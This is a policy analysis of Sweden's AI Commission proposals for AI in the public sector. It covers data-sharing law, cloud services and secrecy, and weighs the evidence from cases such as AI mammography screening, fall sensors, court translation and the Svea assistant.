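The Patient Data Act does not expressly allow staff to use one patient's data to treat another. Its rules assume that staff who use a patient's data take part in that patient's care. A doctor may therefore analyse the genes of the patient in the consulting room, but may not normally open another patient's record to find a better treatment. If the other patient belongs to a different region, healthcare secrecy is a further obstacle.

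This is the commission's strongest example, because the benefit is easy to see and the information would stay within healthcare. But the commission's main proposals would solve only part of the problem. Extending the secrecy-breaking provision to healthcare could help two regions share records, but it would not give a doctor the right to open the record of someone else's patient. That requires a change to the Patient Data Act, which no proposal in the commission's data chapter mentions by name. The example is also little help in deciding whether a tax or benefits agency should have access to medical records, which is much more controversial.

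### Many statutes or one

Sweden supplements the GDPR with many register statutes, which govern how particular authorities may process personal data. They often list the permitted purposes and types of data in detail. Much of this detail is in acts of parliament, so an agency that needs a new type of data may have to wait for parliament to change the law.

The AI Commission proposed to deal with this in two steps. The government would first modernise the existing statutes, use similar wording in all of them and move more of the detail into ordinances, which it can change itself. An earlier inquiry had drafted such rules for the Tax Agency, Customs and the Enforcement Authority. Later, a single framework law would replace the separate statutes. The first step would help agencies keep up with new technology, but it would also move decisions about privacy from parliament to the government. The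 constitution limits this shift, because some intrusions into privacy require an act of parliament.

So far the government has continued with the separate statutes. In March 2026 it ordered a review of the rules for the police, and Regeringen's *En modern och ändamålsenlig dataskyddsreglering för Skatteverkets och Tullverkets brottsbekämpande verksamheter* covers the crime-fighting work of the Tax Agency and Customs. In July it appointed another inquiry to consider simpler rules for certain agencies (Regeringen, *Förbättrade möjligheter att behandla personuppgifter för att motverka felaktiga utbetalningar*, 2026).

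With one framework law for all authorities, the government would have much less to rewrite each time it changes the rules. The June 2026 draft bill would have amended many separate acts. The opinion on it from the Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), *Ytterligare steg mot ett ökat informationsutbyte mellan myndigheter* (2026), lists them, including the Reindeer Husbandry Act and laws on mortgage deeds, elections, social services and the register of dwellings.

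The commission also wanted an inquiry into whether Swedish courts and authorities read the GDPR more strictly than those in other EU countries. It had heard in many meetings that they do, but it doesn't compare actual decisions, so the claim is a reason to hold an inquiry but doesn't establish what it would find. Sweden's own statutes may be part of the difficulty. The government describes the way Sweden ties data protection to secrecy rules as distinctive. Its new secrecy inquiry will, where appropriate, survey how other countries share information between authorities, which is part of what the commission wanted examined.

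### Knowing what data exist

The AI Commission also wanted the law to require modern data management, including a data plan for every public body. It thought that public bodies still managed information as documents, which left data locked inside files and separate IT systems. The plan would describe what data the body holds, how it manages and shares them, and how it will work out what further data it needs.

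To support this, the commission proposed that Statistics Sweden take on a coordinating role and host a Data Steward function, at a cost of SEK 4 million a year. Companies and individuals could ask the Data Steward where to find particular public data. The agencies behind the AI Workshop put the cost of each employee at SEK 1.16 million a year, and at that rate the money would pay for three or four people. That might be enough to answer enquiries, but hardly enough to help almost 680 public bodies improve their data. The commission set aside no money for the bodies that would write the plans, and the work would burden small municipalities most.

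Statistics Sweden would also review the fees for public data, which can be too high for researchers and small companies. Lower fees would probably lead to more use, but agencies that lost fee income would need other funding. The commission also wanted anyone drafting new rules to examine whether the rules suited digital working and what data they would make available.

On common standards, the commission backed an earlier inquiry's proposal for a law on interoperability. The government has since put a bill to parliament, *Nya krav på interoperabilitet vid datadelning inom den offentliga förvaltningen*. In the draft, it proposed requirements for state agencies, municipalities, regions and municipal companies that share data regularly or on a large scale. The government or an agency would decide the details, so the effect depends on what standards they set. On 29 June 2026, another government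 inquiry proposed new tools for sharing data securely (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringens utredning föreslår en satsning för att modernisera datadelningen i offentlig förvaltning*, 2026).

Digg already runs a national data portal that describes datasets and shows where to find them, which is some of what the commission wanted from the Data Steward. Digg's *Förslag på samverkansstruktur och tjänster för data och AI* (2026), published on 29 May, proposed adding resources for AI development to the portal. It also proposed a national structure in which public bodies would identify and prioritise shared problems, and work on them with companies and researchers. Digg found that cooperation exists today but is too fragmented.

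The most useful part of Digg's proposal concerns data that cannot leave the organisation that holds them. Authorised users from other organisations would work on the data in a secure environment, and a shared system would check each user's identity and permissions. One of Digg's two examples is testing AI on health data. This arrangement could reduce the need to move sensitive data while the secrecy inquiry continues, but users would still need a legal right to see and process the data there.

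The proposed cooperation structure is less convincing as a way to reduce fragmentation. Digg says the structure would not replace any existing initiative, so it would be one more body alongside the AI Workshop.

### Cloud services and public documents

Many AI tools run in a supplier's cloud, so using them can mean disclosing secret information to a private company. Since 2023, chapter 10, section 2 a of the Secrecy Act has allowed this when the supplier only stores or technically processes the information on the authority's behalf, unless disclosure would be inappropriate in the circumstances. Ordinary file storage fits this description well, but the AI Commission thought it unclear whether AI services that analyse the content do too. It wanted the government to broaden the provision and say when public bodies can and should use cloud services.

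A broader provision would resolve only the secrecy issue. The GDPR can still be an obstacle when the supplier is outside the EU. An authority also has to consider whether it should give a foreign company control over important data, and whether it can vet the company's staff. The government has since adopted a national cloud policy, which it says should contribute to security, efficiency and innovation in public administration.

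On 3 September 2026 the government also appointed an inquiry into AI, cloud services and the principle of public access. In Sweden, anyone may ask to see an official document unless it is secret. A document is official if an authority holds it and has either received it or drawn it up. AI tools complicate this because they can produce large numbers of new texts and compilations. There are no guiding court rulings on when these count as official documents, according to Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026). In a 2024 case about cloud services, the Supreme Administrative Court found that a document that National Audit Office staff were working on together did not become official merely because they had placed it in an external cloud.

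The inquiry will report by 15 November 2027. It could also clarify section 2 a, because "technical processing or storage" has the same meaning there as in the rules on official documents. But the government asked only for an analysis and a forecast of how AI use will develop, not legislative proposals. If the analysis shows that section 2 a is too narrow for AI services, the government will still have to prepare the broader provision that the commission asked for in 2024.

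## How was AI to spread in agencies, healthcare and municipalities, and has it?

Many of the AI services Swedish public bodies already use rely on the organisation's own data and require none of these legal changes. The AI Commission collected examples to show what wider use could achieve, and presented them alongside the estimate that AI could save the public sector SEK 140 billion a year. The examples involve different kinds of AI, and the quality of the evidence varies even more.

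Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. The courts use it for translation, and the Tax Agency's criminal investigators are getting a tool built on a large language model. Fall sensors in nursing homes and software that reads mammograms only recognise patterns. The commission does not say which kind of AI handles business registrations or answers questions in the Tax Agency's chatbot. The difference matters because a fall sensor can raise a false alarm, while generative AI can also invent a diagnosis in a patient's record.

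### Time saved at the Tax Agency and the courts

The Tax Agency's chatbot, Skatti, held 225,000 conversations in March 2024, ahead of the tax return period, compared with about 50,000 in a normal month. It answered 47 per cent of the questions while the agency's ordinary information service was closed. People clearly use it when they could not otherwise have got help. But these figures do not show how many answers were correct, and the commission does not say how many people contacted the agency again.

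The agency also receives around 300,000 business registration cases a year, which used to require 200 full-time posts. An AI service has shortened the processing time by about three and a half days and freed time for more than 100 employees and 40 managers. This is the most substantial administrative example because the service is in full operation. The employees now do other work, such as quality assurance, so the agency has gained capacity rather than saved money. It is unclear whether they stopped handling registrations or just spend fewer hours on them.

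The National Courts Administration has a service that translates legal texts into Swedish. According to its representatives, the service costs 90 per cent less than a translation agency and takes three seconds instead of three weeks. Using it in all courts could save up to SEK 20 million a year. The comparison is fair when someone only needs to understand the text. If a court has to rely on the exact wording, a person must check the translation, and the commission does not say whether the 90 per cent saving accounts for the cost of checking.

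The Courts Administration expects its masking service to save far more, up to 220 working years or about SEK 300 million annually. That works out to SEK 1.36 million per working year. The agencies behind the AI Workshop use SEK 1.16 million per employee, which would make the same time worth about SEK 255 million.

The weakest calculation concerns interpreting, on which public bodies spend around SEK 1.5 billion a year. The commission assumes that AI could take over in 20 to 30 per cent of cases and save the same share of the cost, SEK 300–450 million. This leaves out the cost of the AI and assumes that the cases it can handle cost as much as the average, although they are probably the short and simple ones. One of the commission's own examples is a conversation held while waiting for a human interpreter, whom the public body still has to pay.

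### Fall sensors in Sundsvall

From January to September 2023, the municipality of Sundsvall tried AI fall sensors in a nursing home. The sensor scans a resident's room with infrared light. Staff and the resident agree on which movements it should react to, and it alerts staff through an app, a text message and the ordinary call system. Falls among the 20 participants dropped by 77 per cent.

The AI Commission does not report the number of falls or a comparison group. With so few residents, one or two people who fall often could account for much of the change. Sundsvall nonetheless calculated that sensors nationwide would save around SEK 8 billion a year. Falls cost SEK 16.8 billion in 2020, including SEK 11.3 billion in direct costs for regions and municipalities. The sensors would therefore have to eliminate almost half of the total cost, or about 70 per cent of the direct cost.

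The SEK 8 billion figure would require the result from one nursing home to hold for nearly everyone who falls, including people who live in their own homes. The sensor only calls for help, so somebody has to be close enough to come. The trial is a good reason to test the sensors in more nursing homes, but the figure is not a usable forecast.

The sensors also raise the question of consent, since many nursing home residents have dementia. A government inquiry has proposed rules on digital technology in social services, including for people with impaired decision-making ability. The Government Offices of Sweden were still preparing those proposals when they published the action plan.

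### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence comes from mammography. When the commission wrote, researchers had reported on 80,000 women in a randomised Swedish trial. The final results, from almost 106,000 women, appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

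Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software marked suspicious areas in the images and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

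The final analysis concerned interval cancers, which doctors find between two screening rounds after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The university presents this as 12 per cent fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues did establish that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20 per cent, the limit they had set. It also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent, without more false alarms. The trial measured accuracy, so it does not show whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

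Many regions have already begun to use the method. Kristina Lång, who led the study, says that starting is fairly easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. But mammography is unusually well suited to AI. It has standardised images, a clear question and a radiologist who still reads every examination, and little municipal work has these features.

### Healthcare gets a coordinator, perhaps

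The AI Commission cited a 2024 comparison of ten OECD countries in which Sweden's healthcare was the least mature in its use of AI. It thought one reason could be that Sweden had no national strategy, targets or action plan for AI in healthcare, and too little investment. It proposed that the eHealth Agency, the state agency for digital health, promote equal conditions for introducing AI, and bring together and coordinate everyone with a role in healthcare. The commission set aside no money for this, even though it had named too little investment as a possible reason for Sweden's low ranking.

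E-hälsomyndigheten liked the idea of becoming a coordinator, but in its consultation reply, *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), it asked the government to investigate the legal and other conditions first. That was sensible, because a coordinator without money or authority over self-governing regions can do little except persuade them. In December 2025 the agency was still offering to take on the role in its annual report on digital development, *Strategiska utvecklingsområden för fortsatt digitalisering av hälsa, vård och omsorg* (2025). The government's action plan does not include this task.

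The government has instead given E-hälsomyndigheten work under the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on access to health data. On 30 April 2026 it told the agency to prepare to be the coordinating authority for digital health (Government of Sweden's *Uppdrag till E-hälsomyndigheten att förbereda för rollen som myndighet för digital hälsa* (2026)). On 25 June it told the agency to support the introduction of a Swedish system for secondary use, which means using health data for purposes such as research and innovation (Government of Sweden's *Uppdrag till E-hälsomyndigheten att stödja införandet av ett svenskt system för tillgång* (2026)). E-hälsomyndigheten considers such access a precondition for benefiting from AI in healthcare, but the access does not help a region decide which AI tools are worth buying.

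It is less certain that Sweden needs the national strategy the commission called for. Of the seven countries the agency compared, France, Finland and Norway have a strategy or similar document for AI in healthcare, while Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden do not. Yet Germany and the Netherlands rank well above Norway in the Global AI Index, and Denmark ranks first of the seven in an EU index of access to electronic patient records. These rankings weaken the claim that the lack of a strategy explains Sweden's position, but they do not show that a strategy is useless, because neither index measures AI in healthcare.

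Regions now use AI mainly for administration, such as writing patient records and scheduling, as well as management and medical imaging. Writing records is the clearest use of generative AI. It could save every clinician time, but a mistake in a record can reach the patient's next doctor. The agency's chapter on AI gives no figures for how many clinicians use such tools or how much time the tools save.

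In 2025, five of the 21 regions accounted for 62 per cent of the AI initiatives. This may partly reflect their size, since the three largest regions have more than half of Sweden's population. The agency attributes slow progress to poorly structured data, unclear rules and divided decision-making. Many regions are also replacing their patient record systems, which is expensive but gives them a chance to introduce new tools.

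### The Swedish health model

The Roadmap's most ambitious idea for healthcare is the "Swedish health model", a large language model trained on patient records, quality registers and genetic databases. It would help clinicians make decisions, identify risk factors and predict how a disease will develop. A new research centre would build the model, an independent foundation would govern it, and a committee would handle data protection and ethics. The committee could also propose a special law, which the project would probably need because of the limits on using one patient's data in another's care.

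The AI Commission estimated that the model could cost SEK 5 billion over five years, or 43 per cent of the cost of the entire Roadmap. But it described the model in a box headed "Vision" and did not include it among its 75 proposals. Under the closest proposal, the innovation agency Vinnova would investigate how the state could finance large projects across several sectors. The eHealth Agency nevertheless welcomed the model in its consultation reply as if the commission had proposed it.

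The commission compared the five-year cost with a single year's healthcare budget of SEK 110.3 billion and called it about four per cent. Spread evenly, the cost would be SEK 1 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent of that budget. There is no calculation behind the sum. The commission was inspired by Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from 2023. Anyone reviving the idea should first find out whether current general-purpose models, given access to Swedish data, could do the same work for less.

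### Svea and the municipalities

Small municipalities, which struggle to recruit people who know AI, have the most to gain from shared tools. One such tool, a digital assistant for public employees called Svea, was under development before the commission published its report. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, runs the project, and more than 60 municipalities, regions and agencies take part. By October 2025, two years after the project began, thousands of people were using the prototype in their daily work, according to AI Sweden's *Lessons learned from Svea* (2025).

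Svea can search an organisation's own documents and base its answers on them, not only on what the language model learned in training. Hundreds of public employees have helped create training data. Secrecy rules prevent the developers from reading users' chats, which makes it harder to see where the assistant fails, so the developers are building a function that lets specially trained users donate harmless conversations.

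The project manager, Jonatan Permert, says technology is not the biggest obstacle. Users are often beginners with generative AI, and they need training and managers who encourage them to use it. Many also work away from a desk and mainly use a mobile phone, so an assistant designed for an office may be of little use to a home care worker, for example.

Permert also warns that 600 public organisations cannot each build their own AI tools. He has an interest in saying so because Svea is the alternative, but the AI Commission and the agencies behind the AI Workshop reached the same conclusion. The argument also applies to Svea, since the workshop plans to offer AI assistants too. The project's third phase, in 2026, was to prepare for permanent operation.

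Svea shows that many public bodies can develop and use a generative tool together. AI Sweden reports no figures on accuracy or time saved, and the participants had chosen to join. Even 10,000 users would be less than one per cent of Sweden's public employees.

### A duty to report

The AI Commission wanted every state agency to report how it was introducing AI responsibly. The government has imposed such reporting duties before, for example on gender equality and on working from home during the pandemic. The commission thought giving every agency the same task would send a signal. It also wanted the government to give special assignments to agencies that had fallen behind and to raise AI in its regular talks with all agencies.

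The government has done part of this. It asked 25 agencies to report on their use of AI, its effects on their working methods, the risks, and their needs for training and cooperation, and they did so in 2025. The Government Offices of Sweden also list assignments or reporting requirements on data and AI for more than 100 agencies, county administrative boards and universities. This effort is broad but falls short of the universal duty the commission wanted. Some of the requirements also concern other matters, such as the AI courses universities offer.

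The action plan says that the 25 agencies reported but does not give their findings, and it sets no common measure of AI use. The reporting duty does not cover municipalities and regions. The commission only urged them to encourage their own administrations, so the government still lacks regular information on AI use in the organisations that run schools, elderly care and hospitals.

Sweden's public sector at least has more examples of AI use than in 2024. The Social Insurance Agency and the Public Employment Service use AI to help process cases, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden leading the way in artificial intelligence* (2025). The Unemployment Insurance Inspectorate has developed a model to detect incorrect benefit payments that the unemployment funds have difficulty finding themselves.

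### Guidance from IMY and Digg

Public bodies often avoid AI because they do not know whether it is legal. The commission therefore wanted to expand the regulatory sandbox that the privacy authority, IMY, has run since 2022. A separate track for public bodies would cost SEK 8 million a year, and IMY would share the lessons from each project. A public body could also ask whether an AI system breaks the rules and get a clear answer "in a reasonable time". Under a parallel proposal, companies would get their answers within four weeks, and it is hard to see why municipalities should get a weaker promise.

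Digg would receive SEK 4 million a year for broader advice on using AI. It already had several guides, including a website on AI in social services. The two sums together would pay for about ten people. They could not answer every public body individually, so the value of their answers would depend on whether other bodies could reuse them. Each body would still be responsible for its own interpretation of the law.

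Digg and IMY delivered joint guidelines on generative AI in January 2025. The guidelines are meant to promote effective, secure and ethical use, but they are only advisory. The eHealth Agency and IMY are assigned to develop legal guidance on the use of health data. Digg was still a separate agency in May 2026, when it published proposals on cooperation around data and AI.

### The Gothenburg school placements

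In 2020 the City of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools. It measured the straight-line distance to each school instead of the actual travel time. A river runs through Gothenburg, so a school that looked close on the map could take a long time to reach.

The AI Commission used the case to explain why public bodies must protect people's trust. The Administrative Procedure Act requires that individuals be able to understand the grounds for a decision. The commission wanted public bodies to be open about their use of AI and developers to use open source code where possible. But it formally proposed only that the government consider asking agencies to develop ethical guidelines "should the need arise".

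Ethical guidelines are a mild remedy, and they do not fit the example. Gothenburg's algorithm was a simple rule that somebody had programmed wrongly. Testing it on real addresses before use would have revealed the error, and a quick way to correct decisions would have limited the harm, but ethical guidelines do not guarantee either safeguard.

In the same chapter, the commission suggests that predictive algorithms could help social services decide which individuals to prioritise to prevent crime. A family can hardly check a prediction that a child will commit crimes the way parents can check the route to a school. The commission also argues that public administration is too cautious and should test more new solutions. That may be right for translation or scheduling, but predicting who will commit crimes needs stricter safeguards than the Roadmap offers.

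The commission expected the EU's AI Act to help by requiring transparency and traceability. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, public bodies depend more on Swedish administrative law and their own checks. The government has asked the Gender Equality Agency to examine how its method for countering gender inequality works at agencies that use AI to support decisions. This examination is narrower than general ethical guidelines but more likely to find an actual fault.

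### Too little about skills?

Örebro University objected that only 13 of the 75 proposals concern skills. The count is correct but understates the commission's effort, because those proposals would cost SEK 2,112 million over five years, 18 per cent of the Roadmap's total. The objection is stronger regarding who would get the training, since most of the money was for university teachers, public education and libraries. A separate proposal on AI skills in the public sector had no budget and mainly urged leaders to learn about AI themselves.

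The commission expected the AI Workshop to train staff from each organisation that joined, and those staff to train their colleagues. This could work in an agency with its own IT department, but it is harder in a care home, where someone has to cover the shift while a colleague is learning.

Experience with Svea suggests that training deserved more emphasis. E-hälsomyndigheten also cites a survey in which only one in four managers thought their organisation had enough digital competence. Sweden's medical degree recently gained a national goal on using digital tools, although students and professional organisations say AI is barely part of the teaching. The nursing degree has no such goal.
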